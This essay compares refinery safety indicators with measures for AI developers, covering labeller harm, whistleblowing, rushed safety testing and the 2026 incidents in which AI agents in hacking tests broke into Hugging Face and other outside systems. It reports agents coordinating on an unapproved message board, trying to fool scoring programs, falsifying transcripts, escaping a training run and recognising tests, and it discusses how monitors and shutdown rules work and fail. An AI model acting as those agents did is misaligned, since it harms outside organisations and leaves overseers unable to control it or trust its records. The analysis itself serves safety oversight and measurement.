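A single refinery has too few serious releases for a useful rate. In 2025 the average American refinery had 0.8 Tier 1 events and two Tier 2 events. A refinery with that average would have no Tier 1 events in 43 per cent of years by chance alone. To detect a doubling of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events combined, it would need about eight years of records before the change and eight after.

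Smaller events are more useful to a site manager because they are frequent enough for a change to show quickly. At Texas City, a doubling of the weekly count of losses of containment would have stood out within a month. But many of those losses were probably minor, and events lower on the triangle are less relevant to major accidents even though there are more of them. A thousand dripping steam valves would make a very stable rate, but managers could learn little about the column from it.

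Reporting also becomes less reliable as events become less severe. A company can hardly hide an explosion, but a near miss enters the records only if someone reports it. CCPS says near-miss reports often increase when a company starts a reporting programme, and considers this initial increase a good sign. A rise can therefore mean that the plant is becoming more dangerous or that its staff are more willing to report near misses, and the count alone doesn't distinguish the two. Targets make the count even harder to interpret. The explosives manufacturers found that when managers set a quota for near-miss reports, workers filed trivial ones that made the serious ones harder to find.

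The Tier 1 and Tier 2 limits create a different temptation, which is to underestimate a release. Engineers use the pressure, the size of the hole and the time it took to close a valve to estimate how much gas escaped, and an honest range might run from 400 to 700 kg. A manager whose bonus depends on Tier 1 events has a reason to prefer a figure just below the limit, such as 490 kg. An auditor could look for this by checking whether many more releases are recorded just below each limit than just above it.

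Automatic records of trips, alarms and bypassed safety devices are harder to distort. Hopkins lists all three among the measures that serious companies already use. But the records are useful only if someone reads them, and no manager at Texas City did.

### Indicators drawn from a plant's own assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the search for indicators that suit every plant was a mistake. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), she observes that engineers judge a design safe only under certain assumptions. They may assume that operators will keep the level within the range of the gauge, that technicians will test the trip every year, and that nobody will work near the vent during a start-up. Accidents happen when such an assumption was wrong from the start or has stopped being true. Her indicators are warning signs that an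 assumption is failing.

The engineers write down the assumptions during the hazard analysis. For each important one, they decide how to check it, how often, who is responsible and what to do if it fails. They can also act in advance. They can make the assumption harder to violate, for example with an interlock that prevents a start-up while people are near the vent, or prepare in case it is false, for example with a flare that burns off escaping vapour.

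At Texas City, this approach would have produced unusually clear indicators. Operators broke the assumption about the liquid level in most start-ups. The company broke the assumption about people near the vent when it put trailers there, a violation visible on a map. Neither check depends on a rate, so both work even though major accidents are rare, and a single misplaced trailer is enough to require action.

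Leveson's method relies on engineers choosing the right assumptions before an explosion, which is harder than choosing them afterwards. The hazard study at Texas City dismissed overfilling as not credible, and Esso never carried out its planned study at Longford. If engineers at Texas City had written down the assumption that the tower could not overfill, someone could at least have checked it against the computer's records, but nobody can check an assumption that no one has thought of.

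The indicators also can't be compared between plants, so they are little use to investors or regulators who want to rank refineries. They cost more to develop than a standard list, and nobody has yet shown in a controlled comparison that plants using them have fewer releases. The case for them rests on their logic and on the number of past accidents in which someone could have found a broken assumption by checking for it.

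## Staff harm and catastrophic failure at AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, can harm their workers and customers in the same ways as other companies. Many researchers think these companies' systems could also cause a catastrophe. As at a refinery, the frequent harms are easier to count than the rare ones, and a director may be tempted to treat a low count of frequent harms as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe is low too.

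### Three groups of harm and their records

| Group | Who suffers | Examples | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-level harm | Employees, contractors, data labellers | Overwork, harassment, distress from harmful content, retaliation | Injury logs, lawsuits, interviews |
| Everyday harm | Users and people affected by a system's decisions | Wrong advice, biased decisions, loss of privacy | Lawsuits, complaints, databases of news reports |
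| Catastrophic AI failure | Large numbers of outsiders | An attack on vital services by an AI agent, theft of a dangerous model, help with a biological weapon | No accidents on this scale, only tests and smaller incidents |

Data labellers sort, tag and grade the text, pictures and video that developers use to train and check AI systems. Many work for contractors in Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among workers who handle violent or abusive material. Few can get specialised support, and confidentiality agreements often stop them from reporting harm. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines,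 and describes similar problems.

OpenAI said it had investigated Equidem's claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task and offers an anonymous support hotline. Interviews can't show how common the harm is, because people with a grievance are more likely to agree to be interviewed.

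An American AI developer could report no injuries while labellers abroad were developing post-traumatic stress from work done for it. OSHA treats a mental illness as work-related only if the worker volunteers a health professional's opinion that it is. It also exempts software publishers from keeping routine injury logs, and its rules do not apply to a contractor's office in Nairobi.

In October 2026 a Nairobi court was hearing a case brought by 184 former Facebook moderators against Meta and its contractors, including Sama, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). The moderators allege psychological harm, unfair dismissal and union-busting. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that they are seeking $1.6 billion in compensation, and that Sama says it paid four times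 the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. The case concerns moderating social media posts, not AI training, though Sama later labelled AI data for Meta too.

Everyday harms can be hard to see even when they are widespread. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs in a way no single patient could have noticed. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so their totals depend partly on what interests journalists.

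The same event can count as both harm to workers and harm to the public. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's camera glasses had captured intimate footage, and that workers in Kenya had to watch and label some of it. The people filmed also lost their privacy.

### Who compares AI developers with process plants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* makes the comparison most directly. Its author used to assess equipment risks at ExxonMobil and now writes for the institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligent AI. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* likens losing control of an AI system to losing control of a plant, but it is mainly about AI that runs plants. Other writers make comparisons with spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear power stations.

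None of these works addresses whether harm to an AI developer's staff rises and falls with the risk of a catastrophe. Applying the distinction between personal and process safety to that question extends the refinery argument without data from AI companies.

*What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has already applied Heinrich's accident triangle to AI. It treats the triangle as the principle behind technical safety and looks for ways to use engineers' tools on AI. The post assumes that AI improves slowly and that its accidents grow more severe over time, so that people can learn from the early ones. It also expresses doubt that the tools suit more powerful systems.

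Hale's objection that only some minor events could have ended in disaster also applies here. A chatbot insulting a customer is very unlikely to lead to a mass-casualty attack. Disaster could more plausibly follow when an agent exceeds its permissions during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Would a growing danger show in staff or product figures?

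Serious process events caused about 3 per cent of lost-workday injuries at European refineries. The equivalent share at an AI developer is probably close to zero, because stealing a copy of a model does not injure staff. If the share is zero, a change in the risk of catastrophic failure cannot be detected from injury data, however much is collected.

Staff surveys are a slightly better guide to the risk of catastrophic failure, but only a few people may know about a particular danger. Suppose ten of a company's 2,000 employees discover that its security is poor. If all ten switch from satisfied to dissatisfied in the next survey, the share of satisfied staff falls by only half a percentage point.

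Turnover has the same problem unless someone looks at who is leaving. Suppose the company normally loses 10 per cent of its staff a year, or 200 people, and five of them come from a safety team of 50. If a bad decision drives out five more members of that team, total departures rise to 205, which is well within the typical chance variation of about 13. Within the team, departures double from five to ten, which would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But the rise would be the same if a competitor had hired those five people.

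Another reason a contented workforce is weak evidence of safety is that people may be happy because they are well paid, believe in the company's purpose and like their colleagues. They may also be sincerely wrong about the risk, like the shuttle engineers Vaughan studied.

In the AI industry, a good product record is more likely than a low injury rate to mislead people about the risk of catastrophic failure. Hardly anyone would infer that a model is safe because its developer's staff are rarely injured, but developers also use the word "safety" for making a chatbot less offensive, less biased and more accurate. Kroll and colleagues criticise developers for treating scores on tests of bias or toxicity as if they measured the safety of the whole system. Training a model to be more polite does not protect its files from theft, just as better ladders do not make a relief valve more reliable.

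Past releases without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. After 20 such releases by a developer, the true risk could still be as high as about 14 per cent per release, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 such releases. These calculations also assume that the models are alike, but each new one can usually do more than the last.

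The space shuttle also flew its early missions without a loss. *Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, reports that the programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions. That rate, 1 in 67.5, is worse than even the 1 in 100 that some engineers had estimated.

Staff harm and catastrophic risk probably share some causes. For example, a tight deadline can exhaust a team and also shorten its tests. Other causes are largely separate. Better counselling would help a labeller who watches violent videos, but it would not stop a model from deceiving its testers. As with culture at refineries, the strength of the connection depends on how much the causes overlap, and nobody has measured that overlap at an AI company.

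### Staff conditions as a barrier

Staff harm and catastrophic failure may be more closely linked at AI developers than at refineries. A refinery's relief valve opens at its set pressure even if the operators are afraid of their manager. AI developers have some automatic barriers too, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but many of their barriers depend on people's judgement. Someone has to choose the tests, notice an odd result, tell a manager, and delay the release, and these barriers fail if staff are too frightened or tired to do those things.

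Working conditions therefore matter in two ways, and the two can come apart.

| Condition | As a harm to staff | As a weakness in a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Violent material without support | Trauma | Workers may rush or misjudge dangerous content |
| Very short task times | Stress and lost pay | Checks become less careful |
| Strict confidentiality agreements | Workers can't seek help or redress | Outsiders don't hear about hazards |
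| Dismissal after a warning | Loss of a job | Colleagues keep quiet next time |

A data labeller's trauma is a serious harm even if it adds nothing to the risk of a catastrophe. A well-paid researcher who has learned not to raise problems may suffer no harm that shows up in records, but her silence removes a barrier against catastrophe. A company that tracks only staff harm or only safety barriers will miss one of these problems.

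Fear can make it much more likely that nobody reports a flaw. Suppose five people notice one, and each has an even chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is about 3 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to one in ten, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 59 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently. In practice, they may all have seen the same colleague lose her job, which would make silence even more likely.

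Data labellers also work under time pressure. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* reports that five freelancers on Scale AI's platform Outlier have filed complaints in four European countries. They write prompts and rank a model's answers. They have 20 minutes for each task, and their pay of $20 an hour is halved if they take longer. A contractor who gave her name as Victoria told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client of another such platform sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

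These accounts come from people who are unhappy or in dispute with the platforms. If they are accurate, a worker grading a difficult answer has a financial reason to stop checking before she is sure. That could plausibly make a model worse. Whether it could contribute to a catastrophe depends on what she was checking, and most such tasks have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

The evidence on safety testers is more relevant. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for such tests from months to days. One person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two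 months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true of tests for known problems, but a week leaves little time to find unknown ones.

### Whistleblowing and departures

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition.

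Such an agreement both harms staff and weakens a barrier. It also suppresses public criticism from former employees. Before May 2024, someone who took the lack of such criticism as a good sign would have been misled, as they would be by an injury rate that is low because workers have stopped reporting injuries.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

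California has since closed part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

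The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a security flaw, a contractor's data labeller, or anyone who goes to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors and their staff. But it protects people who report breaches, so it may not help someone who reports a dangerous but lawful practice.

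Labellers have less protection in practice. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) includes an account from a night-shift worker at Sama, whom it calls Grace. She said the company began looking for leakers after the Swedish newspaper report on Meta's glasses, and recalled the message as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta had ended a major contract. Workers said they had heard that Meta ended it because of the newspaper report. Grace's account is a single anonymous one, and Meta may have had other reasons. Still, labellers elsewhere who heard the story would have good reason to keep quiet about the next problem they saw.

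Some people leave when they can't report a problem safely. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That September William Saunders, who had worked on the same research, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models.

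Saunders's testimony is more useful than Leike's complaint because it describes the state of a particular barrier, which an auditor could check. Leike's statement is a judgement about priorities, and colleagues who stayed could honestly disagree with it. The testimony also shows why morale is a poor guide to this kind of risk, since hundreds of engineers could have been happy in their jobs while the models were open to theft.

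In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose studying former employees' accounts together, because agreement between independent witnesses would strengthen them. But the three witnesses they single out, Kokotajlo, Leike and Saunders, all left one company within a few months of each other, and two had worked on the same team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be. Barkett and colleagues also cite a February 2026 Tech Brew report about people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI amid safety concerns. Similar accounts from separate companies would be better evidence.

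The number of public resignations is hard to interpret. A company where nobody resigns in protest may be safe, or it may have hired nobody who would. Kroll and colleagues point out that the best AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and that some leave because they think their company does not take safety seriously. Each such departure can be a warning, but it also leaves the company with one fewer person checking for safety problems.

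### Two papers on what AI developers can learn from disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to the normalisation of deviance however capable their systems become. Their paper, published in September 2026, names four mechanisms:

- Production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
- False assurance from earlier successes.
- "Structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for the way that dividing work between departments keeps information from the people who need it.
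- The erosion of independent oversight.

They trace these through the Challenger, the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. (Process engineers use some of the same history. AIChE's *When Principles Erode* (2026) draws lessons for chemical plants from the Challenger and two other NASA missions.)

The Challenger disaster is a useful warning for AI developers, since a company that has released several models without disaster can also take its record as proof of safety. The comparison is weaker when it comes to standards. NASA departed from its own rule, but AI has few settled rules, and Barkett and colleagues concede that whatever the industry does tends to become the standard. The term "deviance" therefore fits AI developers poorly, except where a company breaks or loosens its own written policy.

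Three Mile Island began when a relief valve stuck open and confusing instruments misled the operators. Barkett and colleagues blame a habit of informal workarounds. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island. That failure illustrates structural secrecy better than the workarounds do. An AI developer could lose a warning in the same way if the team that tests one model never speaks to the team that releases the next.

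The 737 MAX is the closest match. Its software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator. AI developers likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. But aviation oversight was strong before it eroded, whereas AI had almost no oversight and is now gaining some, as California's new law shows.

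Barkett and colleagues chose the three cases because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms end in disaster, and that "consistency is not proof". Repeated changes to a company's safety policy, for example, could mean that its standards are slipping or that it is learning.

They suggest telling these apart by checking whether the changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. This is sensible, but competitors release new models so often that almost any change will come soon after one. Researchers would have to decide in advance which changes count as loosening and how soon after a release a change must come to count as a response to it.

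In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from disasters that they think AI developers have failed to learn. The lessons are that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

One of their cases, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, involved no physical machinery. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen. This case fits AI developers better than most industrial accidents do, because AI developers also rely on tests that they design themselves and could change when a result is inconvenient.

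Their account of Chernobyl is less reliable. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's revised 1992 report moved most of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, but still found that the operators had run the reactor with too few control rods inserted.

Kroll and colleagues also give "site reliability engineering" as an example of software companies restraining themselves. A company decides in advance how much downtime it will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can overrule them, but the process deliberately makes this difficult.

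Commitments about downtime are good evidence that AI companies could make similar ones about safety. They work because outages are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company. But catastrophic failures are neither frequent nor easy to measure, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

Barkett and colleagues accept that AI systems may become too powerful to control and add organisational drift as a further risk. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of a risk "from AI" in itself and think talk of extinction distracts from harm that existing systems already do. Both expect deadline pressure and ignored warnings to make accidents more likely, but neither measures by how much. Both want dissent to affect decisions, and Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect on a group when the disagreement was not genuine.

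### Where the analogy weakens

An engineer at Longford could have looked up the temperature at which the steel would turn brittle. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's design when it will behave dangerously. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus and that the industry's safety practices often differ from established risk management.

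Companies have also not used all the available methods. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers' safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Refineries have used such methods for decades. A systematic study would require a company to write down assumptions that someone could later check, although it would not supply the missing theory.

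AI developers also have no accident record from which to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. MIRI's engineer puts the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source at a well-run American refinery at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death. For AI, he has to rely on the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction. He admits that the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the survey question covered the whole field, not one project in one year. The survey figure is also only an opinion, which cannot be checked against past failures.

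Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, which makes their test results harder to rely on than those of refinery equipment. If technicians try a safety trip 300 times without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time, because the trip cannot detect a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes generated comments during tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 300 tests without a failure are compatible with almost any failure rate in ordinary use.

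MIRI's engineer describes a related problem by distinguishing evident failures, which operators notice in normal operation, from hidden ones, which emerge only in an emergency. A developer who catches a model deceiving its testers can train it to pass that test, but the training may teach the model to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not exceptional and that older software also surprised its makers. They are probably right about the organisational lessons, but none of their examples of surprising software, such as a faulty security update that crashed computers around the world in 2024, involves a program that behaved better because someone was checking it.

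A refinery operator who ignores a broken alarm may be standing next to the column when it overflows, so workers and their unions have a personal reason to complain about the process. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would mostly hurt people who don't work for the developer. Staff would share the danger, but being at work would not put them at greater risk, and many own shares whose value depends on the next release. The strongest reason to object belongs to outsiders, who usually know the least about what has gone wrong.

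## What AI developers could count instead

AI developers could count two kinds of event that closely resemble a refinery's losses of containment. One is an AI system acting outside what people authorised, for example by getting into a computer unrelated to its task. The other is a copy of a model's files leaving the developer's control, which lets whoever holds the files run the model without the developer's safeguards. Either should count even if no harm follows, as a release does at a refinery.

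In 2026 several developers disclosed events of the first kind. The events involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and most happened while the developer was training or testing a model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report.

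Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

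OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in. The table draws on the technical report and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The tests and training continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
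| 5 July | An alert after agents had taken over and overloaded an internal software store | Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The hindsight objection can be raised about the late-May sign, because one odd agent among many experiments may have looked unimportant. The handling of the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because responders had found both the right test and the message board two weeks before the break-in. But the people who led the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed, because the warning had not reached them.

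Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July, ten days after the break-in began, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

An OpenAI agent got into a system behind the Australian government's Medicare portal in June, but the public did not learn of this until September. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and Australia began a forensic investigation.

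SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case that outsiders uncovered. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

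Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) includes Meta among the companies whose agents reached an outside organisation from a test.

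The incidents had different causes. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that in some of them, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open and the model had been told it was in a simulation. Such a model may not have disobeyed anyone, but the event should still be counted because the barrier between the test and the real world had failed.

Disclosure usually took much longer than it did for Hugging Face. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The true median is probably longer, since the list leaves out incidents that companies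 have not yet disclosed.

### What counts as one event

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the July attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Developers could count the attack as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or about 17,600 unauthorised actions.

The published totals vary just as widely. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by then, and adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested these allegations. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside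 researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

These totals are not comparable without a shared definition. The oil industry had the same problem until the American Petroleum Institute set fixed limits for its four tiers. An AI version might look like this.

| Tier | Possible definition | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent gets into an outsider's system, or model files leave the developer's control | The break-in at Hugging Face in July |
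| 2 | An agent gains forbidden access inside the developer's own systems | The takeover of the software store in June |
| 3 | An agent tries to get past a limit and fails | An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May |
| 4 | Safety work is missing or late | No monitoring of agents' reasoning during the July tests |

In this case, the lower-tier events came before the higher-tier one, but a single sequence chosen because it ended badly cannot show how often that happens. The definitions would also need detailed rules for borderline cases. For example, the agents on DSEwiki wrote to an outsider's website, but wikis usually let visitors edit, so it is debatable whether the agents "got into" anything.

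### Measures for each barrier

Hopkins's three types of measure (safety work done, failures found in tests and failures that occur in use) carry over fairly easily to AI developers. The table applies them to four barriers.

| Barrier | Type A: work done | Type B: failures in tests | Type C: failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what agents can reach | Share of planned tests finished before internal use | Share of mock attacks that got past the limits | Unauthorised actions per million agent tasks |
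| Monitoring | Share of agent tasks monitored | Share of staged violations the monitor missed | Share of real violations that someone else noticed first |
| Stopping an agent | Share of on-call staff who have practised a shutdown | Share of drills that took longer than 30 minutes | Severe alerts after which the agent ran for more than 30 minutes |
| Security of model files | Share of access rights reviewed on time | Share of mock thefts that nobody noticed | Copies found outside approved storage |

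The first type A measure for monitoring would have revealed a gap at OpenAI before July. The company used AI systems to read its agents' written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered most of its internal coding work but not the hacking tests, where agents had fewer safeguards and a reason to break into systems. A company-wide average would have hidden this gap, so the measure has to give separate figures for the most dangerous work.

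OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had by then improved its methods after studying the incident, and a monitor usually does well on an incident its makers have just studied. Staged violations of a new kind would be a better test.

Developers also have to stop a violation after detecting it. After July, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until people intervened. If that is right, the failure was in the shutdown rather than the monitoring, which a single count of "incidents" would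 not show.

Risk managers call figures like these key risk indicators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing them with "key control indicators". For example, a developer might decide that once a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks. This pairing resembles the one in the British guide HSG254, and its advantage is that the developer sets the limits before seeing the results.

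Developers have mostly reported publicly on how their models behave in tests. In September OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents as well as the properties of its models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework committing it to lean towards disclosure even when it was unsure that an incident mattered. This may lead OpenAI to disclose more type C events. The disclosures would help outsiders more if the company also published the number of agent tasks and the results of its drills.

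### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose a developer's agents do ten times as much work one year as they did the year before, while the developer halves the rate of unauthorised actions and buys a much better monitor.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 100 million |
| Unauthorised actions | 40 | 200 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 25% | 80% |
| Recorded actions | 10 | 160 |
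| Recorded actions per million tasks | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| True number per million tasks | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The recorded count rises sixteenfold, although each task has become half as risky. Dividing by the number of tasks removes most of the error, but the recorded rate still rises by 60 per cent because the monitor catches more. To correct for that, the developer has to divide by the share caught as well:

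true rate = recorded actions ÷ (share caught × number of tasks)

The true total matters too. There were 200 unauthorised actions in the second year instead of 40, so the rest of the world faced five times as many. A developer that published only the falling rate would leave out the figure that most concerns a hospital or a bank.

It is hard to measure what share of violations the monitor catches, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed. Testers can stage 100 violations and count how many it flags, although real ones may be harder to spot. They can also compare its findings with another source, such as staff reports. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents. The system found every incident that staff had reported, and others that they had not. If staff had reported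 20 incidents, a monitor that found all of them could still miss 14 per cent of such incidents. The match would be even weaker evidence of how well the monitor catches violations too subtle for staff to notice.

Chance is also a problem when the numbers are small. Even if the developer in the example knew exactly what share its monitor caught, ten recorded actions in the first year would be compatible with a true rate between 1.9 and 7.4 per million, so it could not be sure that the second year's rate of 2.0 was an improvement.

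The total count can also stay steady while serious cases increase. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, while the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. AI developers lack the risk models to weight events as Norway's offshore regulator does, but they could at least count the serious cases separately.

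Finally, the records may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them. The agents made small changes, apparently to fool the scoring program rather than people. Unlike the level gauge that gave a false reading at Texas City, an agent can alter a record to get a better score. Developers therefore need some records that agents cannot access.

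### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Leveson's method of writing down assumptions and checking them would have suited the July tests. The tests relied on agents being unable to communicate, but agents had already done so by mid-May. The tests were also safer if the tasks had solutions. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Anyone with the earlier results could have counted the unsolved tasks before the tests began, though their relevance to safety would not have been obvious.

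Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, a method for finding hazards in the way people and machines control a system. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when they should not have, or started or ended it too early or too late. Lastly, they work out how each error could happen.

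This list fits the events of 2026 well when applied to the commands that stop and restart a test. Staff did not stop the test on 27 June. They restarted the tests on 7 July while the danger remained. On 20 September, if California's account is right, the order to stop came two hours late. Although known failures are easy to sort into categories, an analyst could have written down all three possibilities in April without knowing anything about Hugging Face, and each suggests a drill. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* tried the method on a published AI safety argument and concluded that the method can find causes that less structured ones may miss.

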